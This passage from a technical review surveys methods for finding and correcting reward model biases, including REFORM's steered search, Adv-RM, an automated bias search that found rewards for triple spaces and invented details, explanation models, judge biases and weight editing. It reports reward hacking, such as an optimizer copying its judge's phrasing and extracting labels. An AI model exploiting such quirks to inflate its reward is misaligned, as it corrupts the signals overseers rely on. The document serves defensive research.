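Shared biases are probably common because many reward models learn from the same data. Pairing any two of the Skywork-trained models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested would probably hide their shared preference for longer answers. Beigi, Jin and colleagues also blame biases from shared training data for Adv-RM's weaker results in a later comparison with a gated reward (*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, 2026).

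Adding more reward models helps less than their number suggests. Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four reduced error only about as much as 1.5 independent models would. They measured error against another learned model, and the calculation counts that model's mistakes as errors shared by the panel, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.

### Steering an answer one token at a time

REFORM searches for bad responses that score high without using a second reward model. It starts with a *misaligned policy*, a language model trained on the preference data with the labels reversed so that it writes the kind of answer people rejected. It then uses the reward model's scores to guide this policy towards high-scoring answers. If this works, the answer is still bad but the reward model scores it as good.

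Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the misaligned policy proposes its five most probable next tokens. The reward model scores the unfinished answer with each candidate added, and the method looks for the token $v$ that maximizes

$$r(x, y_{\text{so far}}, v) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{bad}}(v \mid x, y_{\text{so far}})$$

The first term is the reward model's score. The second favours tokens to which the misaligned policy assigns high probability, which keeps the text readable. $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

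Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the policy is about to answer the egg question. It gives "Perhaps" a probability of 0.5 and "Definitely" a probability of 0.2. The reward model scores these openings 0.1 and 1.8. The totals are −0.25 and 1.00, so the answer begins with "Definitely". If the policy goes on to recommend 40 minutes, the search has found a confident wrong answer with an inflated score.

REFORM also searches for good answers that score too low. An ordinary aligned policy proposes the tokens, and the method favours those that lower the score. The published formula for this search has the wrong sign on the probability term, so it would favour improbable tokens. The code in the paper's appendix has the correct sign. It also samples from the five candidates instead of always taking the best one.

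The method assumes that the reward model can score unfinished answers, although it was trained only on complete ones. Pathmanathan and Huang concede that this is theoretically imperfect, but rely on earlier work in which it worked well enough in practice.

Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM's search with random edits and with asking a language model to change particular attributes of an answer. REFORM was clearly better at finding good answers that score too low. It was no better than the alternatives at finding bad answers that score too high, which are the ones a policy can exploit, and it found fewer of these than of the wrongly low-scoring good answers. The search found more of these bad answers when it considered ten or more candidate tokens, but the text became less readable, so the researchers kept the limit at five.

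### Retraining with REFORM's answers

REFORM applies the search to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which the reward model already ranks correctly by the widest margin. Pathmanathan found in earlier work that such pairs strongly influence what a reward model learns. A weak-model method would give the least weight to pairs like these, but REFORM keeps their weight and adds counterexamples.

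A bad variant counts as a failure only if it outscores the pair's chosen answer, and a good variant only if it scores below the rejected one. Each failure then becomes a new pair with the correct label. This increased the training set from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs for Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data, and from 73,907 to 81,297 for BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Both increases are exactly 10%, or two new pairs for every selected one. If the test had rejected any variants, fewer pairs would have been added, so these figures may be upper limits. Even at these sizes, REFORM's training sets were far smaller than RRM's, which were eight times the size of the original data.

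The new reward model has to train from scratch. When the researchers continued training the old model on only the new pairs, its accuracy on BeaverTails fell from 68.8% to 51.5%, barely above chance. Adding a penalty meant to keep the model close to its earlier state raised this only to 52.3%. Retraining from scratch gave 67.0% on BeaverTails, and on the Helpful-Harmless data it lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 62.7%. Each dataset has 512 test pairs, so the drops after full retraining are about nine pairs and three pairs, which could easily be chance.

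To test robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang had a language model alter the test answers in four ways:

- It rewrote them at much greater length.
- It put harmful words in capitals.
- It repeated harmful words.
- It misspelled harmful words.

They then measured how far accuracy fell for reward models built on Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, two open language models. On average, accuracy fell less with REFORM than with ordinary training or RRM, though REFORM did slightly worse on capitalization.

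This test provides only indirect evidence about exploits. As the paper defines it, the test alters the preferred answer and checks whether that answer still scores higher than the rejected one. A reward model that gave extra points for padding or repetition would pass easily, because the altered answer would score even higher. The results therefore show that REFORM's models are less likely to underrate a good answer with odd presentation, but not that they have stopped overrating bad answers.

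The published examples fit this reading. The original reward model gave −11.8 to a refusal to help falsify public records, and REFORM's model gave it 5.7. The score for a harmless explanation of a drug rose from −19.6 to 6.1. But the score for a harmful answer about robbing a petrol station also rose, from −13.4 to −4.8.

Policies trained with REFORM's reward model were about as safe as those trained with the original one, or slightly safer. This held for best-of-16 selection, reinforcement learning and DPO. But the reinforcement learning runs used early stopping, so they did not test REFORM's model under the prolonged optimization that Adv-RM's repaired models withstood.

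### How each method decides that an answer is bad

Adv-RM treats an answer as bad because a second reward model scores it very low, while REFORM does so because of where the answer came from. Both can be wrong, and neither checks with a judge before retraining.

When REFORM steers a misaligned policy towards high scores, it can turn a bad answer into a good one. Suppose the policy has written "Boil it for" and its five candidates for the next token include "40" and "10", where 10 minutes is correct. If the reward model scores "10" higher, the search may produce a correct answer, which the new pair would then mark as rejected. Similarly, steering an aligned policy towards low scores can turn a good answer into a bad one. The more accurate the reward model is, the more often its steering will improve a bad answer instead of exposing a fault.

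The chosen answer in a pair can also be flawed. In one of REFORM's examples, the search found an answer that gives misspelled advice on stealing personal data, but the dataset's chosen answer gives similar advice in correct English. Training on that pair teaches the reward model to penalize misspellings rather than harmful advice.

People agreed that Adv-RM's answers were worse in 79% to 100% of pairs, depending on the reward model. At 79%, about 200 of 1,000 new pairs would have a label that people did not support. Reading 1,000 pairs takes a few days, which is short compared with several hundred hours of computing. Pathmanathan and Huang also suggest human labelling to improve REFORM's pairs.

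REFORM can in principle find biases that Adv-RM misses, because it doesn't depend on two reward models disagreeing. But its policies learned from the same comparisons as the reward model. If people chose the confident answer 85% of the time, reversing the labels teaches the misaligned policy to sound hesitant. "Definitely" may then never be among its five candidates, and the search would miss the bias towards confidence.

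The two methods also differ in how much compute they need. REFORM doesn't train a new policy for each search, but it needs an aligned and a misaligned policy to start with. A developer can approximate both by steering an existing model. REFORM scores five candidates for each token, so a 500-token answer takes 2,500 reward model evaluations. Adv-RM takes 192 GPU hours for each search, but its policy can then generate as many answers as the developer wants, using the ordinary amount of compute for each.

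REFORM's answers are mostly readable but contain misspellings, stray capitals and garbled words. Adv-RM's are often visibly broken, with missing punctuation and gibberish, and a policy held close to its starting point might never write them. They still seem to matter, since training on them made later policy training more stable. Both searches begin from text that a language model would plausibly write, so they miss some faults. For example, *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that even the reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2 can score complete gibberish above good answers.

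Adv-RM is the better supported choice for a developer who already has an independent second reward model, because it was tested with policies that optimized hard against the repaired model. REFORM is more useful when a reward model underrates good answers, such as clumsily worded refusals.

With either method, someone still has to work out what the answers it finds have in common. Pathmanathan and Huang say that their search finds failures but not the reasons for them. A careful reader would notice missing punctuation after a few examples, but could miss a slight preference for one way of opening a paragraph, spread over a thousand answers on unrelated subjects.

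## Searching for biases that can be stated in words

A search can also describe a bias in a sentence, such as "the reward model favours extra spaces between words". A developer can read the sentence, look at a few examples and accept or reject it within minutes. The sentence specifies an edit to make to a response, so anyone can test it on new prompts.

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses a language model to propose sentences describing candidate biases, tests each one by editing answers, and has the language model write variations on the most promising ones. *RewardExplainer* uses similar edits to train a language model to explain a reward model's scores.

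### Two measurements that define a bias

Wang and colleagues start with a feature $A$ that someone can describe in words. They make counterfactual pairs with and without the feature and measure two things:

$$R(A) = \text{average of } \left[\, r(x, y_{\text{with}}) - r(x, y_{\text{without}}) \,\right], \qquad J(A) = \text{average of } j(x, y_{\text{with}}, y_{\text{without}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, and $j$ is 1 if a judge prefers the version with the feature, 0 if the judge prefers the other version, and 0.5 for a tie. The feature is a bias if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$, meaning that the reward model favours it and the judge dislikes it.

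Suppose an edit adds an invented quotation to three answers about boiling eggs, and their scores change by +1.2, +0.6 and −0.3. The average change, $R(A)$, is 0.5. If the judge prefers the original in two pairs and calls the third a tie, $J(A)$ is 0.17, and the quotation counts as a bias.

The judge supplies the outside information that preference data lack. Wang and colleagues used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and expected the choice to matter little, as long as the judge was capable and broadly shared human values. But if the judge shares a bias with the reward model, $J(A)$ will be above 0.5 and the search will discard the feature.

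### Proposing, testing and varying candidates

The search covers one topic at a time, because a reward model may favour a feature only for certain prompts. Wang and colleagues studied Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. They first checked seven formatting features. On a broad mix of prompts, the model favoured only bold type, but on requests for how-to guides it also strongly favoured lists. For the main search, they wrote 20 topics, from Python debugging to conspiracy theories, and had language models write the prompts for each.

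For each topic, the search has five stages:

1. *Hypotheses.* Six open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model reads several answers to one prompt with their scores and suggests features that might explain the differences. The researchers reversed the scores it saw and asked for features of low-scoring answers, which steers the suggestions towards faults. They also left out any mention of reward model bias, so that the model would not recite well-known examples. Merging similar suggestions leaves 64 candidates.
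2. *Testing.* A rewriter, GPT-5 mini, adds each feature to a small batch of answers and changes as little else as possible. The program then measures $R(A)$ and $J(A)$.
3. *Selection.* The program drops up to 40% of candidates for low $R(A)$ and up to 30% for high $J(A)$. From the rest it keeps the 16 closest to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures.
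4. *Mutation.* A language model writes four variations on each survivor, and testing starts again. After five rounds the search has tried 320 candidates and keeps ten.
5. *Validation.* Three rewriters from different companies (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) repeat the edits on new prompts. Both measurements have to be statistically significant after a correction for the number of candidates. The researchers then remove duplicates and any feature that they think people would not mind.

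To save money, Wang and colleagues usually compared the rewritten version with the original, instead of rewriting both versions as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. The changes a rewriter tends to make can therefore affect the score difference, which makes agreement between several rewriters more important.

### How the search arrived at triple spaces

The most surprising result came from questions about the assistant's opinion of political events. One of the sampled answers happened to contain a typing error, which led to a candidate about typing errors and then to three descendants:

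| Step | Feature | Change in score, $R(A)$ | Judge's preference, $J(A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Small typing or spelling mistakes | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Words that appear twice in a row | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Words separated by extra spaces | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Words separated by triple spaces | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model penalized the first two features, typing errors and doubled words, so neither was a bias. It penalized doubled words more. A search that kept only features with a positive $R(A)$ would have abandoned this line of features immediately. This search continued it because selection also considers the judge's preferences. The judge almost never preferred an answer with typing errors and never preferred one with doubled words.

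At step 2, the score change became positive. At step 3, the description became more exact, and the judge's preference for the edited version dropped from 22% to 3%. The score gain also fell, so neither candidate beats the other on both measures, and selection can keep both. These figures come from small batches. On the final test set, inserting triple spaces raised the score by 1.00 to 1.27 points, depending on the rewriter, and the judge preferred the edited version 2% of the time.

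The bias depends heavily on the topic. When Wang and colleagues tested triple spaces on all 20 topics, the effect ranged from +2.37 points for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails. The average was only +0.07, so a search that pooled all the prompts would probably have rejected the feature. A developer who tests for a bias on one general set of prompts can miss it for the same reason.

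### Seventeen candidates, ten confirmed

The search produced 17 final candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics. Wang and colleagues then tested them on prompts that the search had never used. For the reward model and the judge separately, the effect had to hold with at least two of the three rewriters. The test takes the second smallest of the three p-values, doubles it, multiplies by 17 for the number of candidates, and requires a result below 0.01. Ten candidates passed for both. These six, four that passed and two that did not, show how the results varied:

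| Feature added | Topic | Change in score (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku, Grok) | Judge's preference | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces | Political opinions | +1.27, +1.20, +1.00 | 2%, 2%, 2% | yes |
| Unsourced quotation from a named official | Made-up events | +1.29, +1.24, +1.10 | 18%, 14%, 8% | yes |
| Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.80, +3.20, +2.46 | 21%, 26%, 17% | yes |
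| Encouragement to gather evidence | Conspiracy theories | +1.73, +2.08, −0.17 | 32%, 55%, 11% | yes |
| "Hope this helps!" at the end | Python debugging | +0.96, +0.93, +0.88 | 50%, 50%, 50% | no |
| Long bullet points | TikTok ideas | +6.37, +0.27, +0.99 | 33%, 18%, 27% | no |

Some confirmed results are weaker than others. Encouraging a conspiracy theorist to gather evidence passed because two rewriters' edits raised the score and two rewriters' edits were worse according to the judge, but only GPT-5 mini's edits did both. The same is true of one other confirmed candidate, describing the mistakes that get people caught. A stricter test would require the same two rewriters to produce both effects, and only eight candidates would pass it.

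GPT-5 mini's edits produced the largest score change for 12 of the 17 candidates. GPT-5 mini was also the only rewriter used in the search, so selection probably favoured features that it happened to add in a way that raised the score. Long bullet points are the extreme case, with a gain of 6.37 points under GPT-5 mini and 0.27 under Claude Haiku. Anyone running this search should treat the figures from the search rounds as inflated and rely on results from new prompts and new rewriters.

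"Hope this helps!" failed for a different reason. It raised the score by about 0.9 points with every rewriter, but the judge showed no preference either way, and the definition requires a preference against the feature. The phrase is still a spurious feature, because it raises the score without making the answer better, and a policy could learn to end every answer with it. Developers should therefore keep a second list for features that raise the score without changing the judge's preference, and a mention of a goblin might well belong on it.

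The quotation bias was part of a larger one. The prompts asked about events that sound plausible but never happened. One original answer declined to discuss a newspaper's correction, and the edited version added a denial from an editor named Jane Doe. After seeing such cases, Wang and colleagues wrote a broader feature by hand to cover specific, false details that are not obviously wrong. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, about twice as much as adding a quotation, but the judge preferred the edited answer only 15.6% of the time. They suggest that such a bias may partly explain why RLHF can make a language model more convincing to people without making it more accurate.

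This finding about a leading reward model is important, and a person had to generalize from the sentence that the search returned. If a developer had corrected only for quotations, the model might still have rewarded other invented details.

### Search depth and planted biases

To test whether mutation helped, Wang and colleagues compared three searches, each with 320 candidates per topic. One used five rounds with four variations per survivor, another used three rounds with eight, and the third tested all 320 at once. They scored each search by summing the $R(A)$ of the biases it found, discounting any that resembled a stronger one. In the six topics that yielded results, the five-round search generally did best and the single round worst. They ran each configuration only once, so this is suggestive at most. The history of the triple-space bias is better evidence for mutation, because its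 lineage began with features that the reward model penalized.

They also planted biases to test whether the search would find them. They took one reward model and made two copies of its scores, adding a bonus for a chosen feature in one and subtracting it in the other, with random noise in both. The copy with the bonus served as the reward model and the other served as the judge. The planted features were an opening such as "Sure", section headings, and lists.

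The hypothesis stage often proposed the right feature even when the bonus was tiny compared with the noise. Wang and colleagues conclude that the language model does not propose only features that separate high scores from low ones. It may suggest lists and cheerful openings because they are common in chatbot answers. All three planted features were familiar, so the test gives little evidence about how well the stage would find strange biases.

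Recall depended more on how often the feature appeared in the sampled answers than on the size of the bonus, and it was highest when many answers had the feature and many lacked it. Each data point comes from only ten trials, and the experiment covers only the hypothesis stage, so nobody knows how often the full search would recover a planted bias.

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence about coverage. It runs a similar loop on language models that act as judges. The loop starts with seven known biases and writes them into rejected answers. A larger model then reads the judge's explanations for its mistakes and names further biases. In one round on a quarter of a benchmark, the loop found 12 biases in a Mistral model. On the full benchmark, it found 27. The number found therefore depends on how much data the search covers and does not estimate how many biases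 remain.

That loop accepted any bias that raised the judge's error rate, however slightly, which helps explain why it found 14 to 48 biases per model. The loop also needs explanations, but an ordinary reward model gives only a score.

### Training a model to explain the scores

*RewardExplainer* uses the results of its tests to train an *explainer*, a language model that reads a prompt and two answers and states in a few short sentences what may have made the reward model score one answer higher. The main experiments use explainers with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

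The explainer first learns to imitate explanations that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 pairs of answers. It then proposes several explanations for each of 4,000 more pairs. A rewriter tests each explanation by adding the feature it describes to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise that answer's score, and removing the feature from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. DPO then trains the explainer to prefer explanations that pass both tests over those that don't.

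One test used the question "Why can cattle fly?" The proposed explanation for the difference in scores was that the better answer responded directly before giving any background. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03, and removing the direct denial from the better answer lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75. The explanation passed the test, but answering directly is a virtue. These tests show what the reward model responds to, but a judge still has to decide whether that response is a bias.

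For an explainer built on the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, the share of explanations that passed both tests was:

| Reward model | GPT-4o | Explainer, first stage only | Explainer, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |

On FsfairX, adding the feature worked for 65.3% of the explanations, and removing it worked for 58.6%. An earlier method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes passed both tests 21.1% of the time. The feedback helps. Three training runs on RM-Mistral-7B gave almost the same result.

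Still, more than half of the explanations fail at least one of the two tests. Some will pass by luck, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If every edit moved the score up or down at random, a quarter of the explanations would pass both tests. A developer should therefore treat the explanations as hypotheses and rerun the edits before acting on any of them.

Training an explainer with four or eight billion parameters takes about three and a half hours on one A100 GPU, plus the rewriting calls. This is far less compute than an Adv-RM search takes.

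### From explanations to retraining

To look for biases, *RewardExplainer* used 50 pairs for each reward model. It kept an explanation only if the reward model's choice contradicted the human choice for that pair and the explanation passed both editing tests. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the remaining explanations.

For RM-Mistral-7B, this left six biases: padding, polished or prestigious wording, repeating the user's own context, adding neighbouring topics, assertive wording, and precise-looking statements of uncertainty. For the last of these, "You can expect around 70% accuracy" became an answer with a made-up confidence level of 80–90%.

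The first condition is a weaker test than having a judge assess the feature itself. A person may have rejected an answer because it was wrong, while the reward model favoured it because it was well organized. Good organization would then meet both conditions. GPT-5.5 has to filter out such cases, so a person should read the list before anyone trains on it.

To make retraining data, the researchers had GPT-4o write each bias into the rejected answers of 500 ordinary preference pairs. A second GPT-4o call checked that the chosen answer was still better and that only the rejected answer showed the bias. For RM-Mistral-7B, 775 of 3,000 attempts passed this check and a length limit. The researchers mixed these pairs with an equal number of ordinary ones and continued training the reward model. As a control, they trained another copy on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary.

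| Test (accuracy, %) | Reward model | Before | General data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardHackBench | FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| | RM-Mistral | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| | Skywork | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | FsfairX | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| | RM-Mistral | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| | Skywork | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |
| JudgeBench (general ability) | FsfairX | 58.6 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
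| | RM-Mistral | 63.5 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| | Skywork | 70.7 | 71.5 | 70.3 |

On RewardHackBench, FsfairX gained 7.6 points with the targeted data and 4.6 with ordinary data alone, which served as the control. The discovered biases account for the other 3.1 points, less than half of the gain. The corresponding figures are 2.5 points for RM-Mistral and 0.4 for Skywork. The targeted data made a larger difference on JudgeBiasBench, where it added 5.3 points beyond the control for FsfairX and 4.4 for RM-Mistral.

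The targeted data made almost no difference for the Skywork model, which began with the fewest faults on these tests. The method may do little for a reward model that already resists familiar tricks, or 50 pairs may be too few to expose the tricks that still work on it.

*RewardExplainer* says it works without predefined bias categories. Its explainer writes free text, but known categories shaped its training. About a fifth of the pairs came from two collections of known reward-hacking patterns, one of them by Bharadwaj and colleagues. The prompt for generating explanations also lists possible shortcuts, including unnecessary length, redundancy, prestige language and confidence. Padding, prestigious wording and assertive wording then appear among the six discoveries. These are more precise descriptions of known biases, and none is as unexpected as triple spaces. They seem useful for retraining,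 but they are weak evidence that the method finds unknown biases.

### Finding candidates inside the reward model

Hypotheses can also come from the reward model's internal state. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild that state using only a few of its many thousands of features at a time. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on six layers of a seven-billion-parameter reward model, with 32,000 features per layer. They estimated each feature's effect on the score, removed the 300 most influential one at a time, and read the texts that activated each one. They then edited prompts to check their interpretations. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised the score, as did telling users that they were right, while web addresses lowered it.

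Removing the features often closed only part of the score gap, so the interpretations were incomplete. Riggs and Brinkmann also examined only the 2,000 pairs with the largest gaps. When a commenter asked whether simply reading high-scoring answers would have worked as well, Riggs and Brinkmann had no comparison. Wang and colleagues report that their first attempts with sparse autoencoders were less fruitful than their search, though they still consider the approach viable.

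The features have no names. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) has GPT-4o describe each one from the texts that activate it, then sorts the features by whether they align with human preferences. This sorting cannot expose a bias that people share. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, avoid having to name the features by assigning them in advance to attributes such as length and confidence, but this again requires a list of biases to look for.

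Developers can also describe the preference data before they train a reward model. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to learn readable descriptions of preference data. These descriptions might show where a bias comes from, but they cannot show which features a particular reward model will learn or, for the reasons Lin and colleagues proved, which features are spurious.

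### What a search in words can miss

A language model is unlikely to propose a feature that appears in none of the answers it is shown. This limits *RewardExplainer* most, because it explains the difference between two existing answers. Mutation helps, since five of the final candidates, including triple spaces, appeared in none of the sampled answers. But mutation only finds features close to those the samples suggest. Wang and colleagues sampled from small or fairly old models, whose habits may differ from those of the policy a developer plans to train. Sampling from that policy would be better. Adding the answers that Adv-RM finds would also give the language model stranger text to describe.

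Some biases are hard to put into words. For example, Fein and colleagues found a preference for the style of certain language models, and no short instruction would get a rewriter to add that style and nothing else. Wang and colleagues' search also discourages features that require major changes to an answer. This keeps the edits clean but excludes most biases about overall length or the order of an argument.

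Even a small edit can change more than one thing. In one of *RewardExplainer*'s examples, the feature was a question asking which type of wave the user meant. The rewriter added the question but also deleted an irrelevant one about waves on the moon, so either change could have caused the 2.5-point rise in the score.

The edits by Wang and colleagues passed several checks. In one, a language model saw a sample of the edited pairs and guessed which feature had been changed, and its guess essentially matched the real one 93% of the time. This shows that the intended change was the most noticeable one, but a side effect could still have changed the score. Several of the published pairs start with a bare refusal such as "I can't help with that." Adding advice about mental health makes that answer both longer and more caring, and the reward model may simply be giving higher scores to any answer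 that does more than refuse.

Lai and colleagues' edits raised one model's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. To try to rule out length as the cause, they cut the edited answers back to about their original length, and the rate fell to 27.9%. They conclude that length is not the main cause, even though shortening the answers removed most of the increase. But the cuts may also have removed the text that carried the bias, so the result is hard to interpret.

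A better control would add a neutral sentence of the same length in the same place. If that raises the score as much as adding the named feature does, the search returned a description of the wrong bias.

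## Turning what the search found into a correction

A search gives the developer a set of suspicious answers or a sentence describing them. The developer still has to confirm that the feature these answers share is bad, choose how to change the reward, and decide how large the change should be.

### Choosing a judge

A judge will hide any bias it shares with the reward model under test, whether the judge is a person, a language model or a second reward model. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a language-model judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. Suppose an edit makes answers about boiling eggs sound more confident but drops a useful detail, which lowers their quality by 0.3 points. An unbiased judge would prefer the edited version 43% of the time, so the search would confirm an exploit. A judge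 that adds 0.5 points for a confident tone would score the edited version 0.2 points higher than the original and prefer it 55% of the time. The search would then discard a real exploit, and its results wouldn't show the mistake.

The judge's bias therefore has to be smaller than the harm the feature does. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured such biases with JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 of them. For style biases, a language model edited human-labelled pairs of answers, adding the feature to the worse answer and weakening it in the better one. The main measure is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong after the edit. Some wrong verdicts also become right, so the last column below gives the net fall in accuracy.

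| Judge | Accuracy on original pairs | Correct verdicts that turned wrong | Net fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% | 21.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | 11.8% | 4.9 |
| Prometheus-7B, trained as a judge | 66.1% | 42.4% | 20.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 11.4% | 1.5 |
| The Allen Institute's reward model | 83.1% | 23.3% | 14.2 |

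Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its verdict in both directions almost equally often, so much of its 10.2% is inconsistency rather than bias towards the added features. The average also hides large differences between features. Its correct verdicts turned wrong in 22.1% of cases when the worse answer had attractive formatting, but in only 1.7% when it had needless specific detail. A developer should therefore test a judge on the feature the search found. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

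Accuracy is a poor guide to a judge's biases. The two reward models in the table are equally accurate on the original pairs, but one is twice as easy to mislead. Five of the seven reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested lost more than 20% of their correct verdicts, which is another reason not to rely on a second reward model alone. The Skywork model in the table resisted these biases well, but it still rewards triple spaces on some topics.

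JudgeBiasBench itself may miss some shared biases. Gemini 2.5 Pro rechecked the rewritten pairs, and the researchers dropped those in which it no longer preferred the originally better answer. This removed 209 of the 500 length pairs. In some, the rewriting had probably changed which answer was better, but in others the extra length may have biased Gemini's choice. People checked only a sample of the surviving pairs, so nobody knows how many of the removed pairs were of each kind.

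Adding more judges does not help if they make the same mistakes. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with various judges supplying the reward. The smaller judges tended to doubt correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 such answers in the training set. The policy trained with it refused 98% of new questions about such capitals, although it had known them all before training. In a related run, changing only the 12 verdicts by hand raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%.

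A majority vote of five judges did almost the same damage, because judges from different companies rejected the same correct answers. Policies trained with an answer key or with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, refused at most 2% of these capitals. By contrast, when a judge wrongly accepted a single answer, the policy memorized it for that question, and the mistake barely affected its answers to new questions. Yue and Vance trained policies rather than reward models, but their results suggest that scattered wrong labels in correction pairs matter less than a consistent error about one kind of answer. It is therefore worth sorting a judge's verdicts by topic before trusting its overall accuracy.

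Agreement between two model judges can also look better than it is. When Zhou and colleagues built training pairs, GPT-4o wrote the biased answers and checked them, rejecting 11.9%. A second model, from another company, agreed with 83.7% of its decisions. But if the second model had rejected the same share at random, the two would have agreed about 79% of the time. The human check is better evidence. Two annotators confirmed that the better answer was still better in 96 of 100 surviving pairs.

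Fake references and rich formatting sway human judges as well as language models, according to earlier research cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). Tone and formatting don't affect a unit test or an answer key, but these work only for questions with a checkable answer, and a policy can exploit a test it can see. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that in production systems, an automatic prompt optimizer learned to copy its judge's phrasing and extract labels from its environment, until the developers added fixed, rule-based controls.

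A sensible arrangement uses checkable tests wherever they exist and a strong model from another company for the remaining pairs, and has people reread a sample for each feature. They should also read some of the candidates that the model rejected as harmless, because a shared bias would be among them.

### When the verdict depends on the answer

Some features are bad in one answer and good in another. The phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is padding in front of a correct answer but a useful warning in front of a wrong one. For a reward model that can tell right from wrong on a task, Fein and colleagues propose this ranking:

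$$r(\text{correct}) \ge r(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

If ten minutes is the right time for an egg, a plain "10 minutes" should score highest and a plain "40 minutes" lowest. All five reward models in the study got the bottom of this ranking wrong, scoring the plain "40 minutes" above the hedged one.

A judge's average verdict would miss this fault. If half of the answers are wrong, a perfect judge prefers the hedged version half of the time, so hedging looks harmless. The developer has to split the verdicts by whether the answer is correct, then make training pairs in which the hedged version is rejected when the answer is correct and chosen when it is wrong. Putting hedges only in rejected answers, as researchers do with padding, would make the reward model favour overconfidence even more.

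### Retraining and fine-tuning

The most direct way to apply a finding is to add the new pairs to the original data and retrain the reward model from scratch, as Adv-RM and REFORM do. Fine-tuning the existing model takes less compute, but the developer has to mix in ordinary pairs, as in *RewardExplainer*, because the new pairs alone can ruin the model's accuracy.

The choice of training pairs matters more than the choice of loss. Zhou and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen2.5-7B with and without rejected answers that GPT-4o had written to show particular biases. They also compared an ordinary pairwise loss with one that contrasts the chosen answer with several rejected answers at once. With the pairwise loss and no biased answers, 33.3% of correct verdicts became wrong on JudgeBiasBench. Changing only the loss reduced this to 30.4%, adding only the biased answers reduced it to 14.4%,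 and doing both reduced it to 12.2%. A developer can therefore keep the usual loss and focus on checking the pairs.

### Editing the reward model's last layer

Editing changes a trained reward model without further training. The subtraction method of Fein and colleagues worked for length, hedging and answer position, but sycophancy and model style were harder to correct, apparently because no single direction in the internal state captures them. BiasReducer, a related method by Liu and colleagues, prepares a set of corrections once and then chooses among them for each new dataset. It edits only the weights $w$ in the last layer, which turn the internal state $h$ into the score $r = w \cdot h + b$.

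To prepare the corrections, they used about 67,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection. A network similar to a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild the difference between the internal states of the chosen and rejected answers. The researchers reserve one of its features for each of seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. Text measurements such as word counts tie each feature to its attribute, and for most attributes so do rewrites that add or remove it. The method then finds the direction $C$ in which the internal state varies with the feature, and edits the weights:

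$$w' = w - \lambda \, \frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C} \, C$$

Suppose the internal state contains only two numbers, one for length and one for correctness, with weights 2 and 1. Long answers have length 1 and short ones 0.2. Correct answers have correctness 1 and wrong ones 0. The length correction then changes the scores as follows:

| $\lambda$ | Weight on length | Short correct | Long wrong | Long correct | Short wrong |
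|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.6 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −0.4 |

Without a correction, the long wrong answer scores higher than the short correct one. With $\lambda = 1$, length no longer affects the score. For each attribute, BiasReducer tries 12 values of $\lambda$ from 0.125 to 2 and keeps the one that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than two points.

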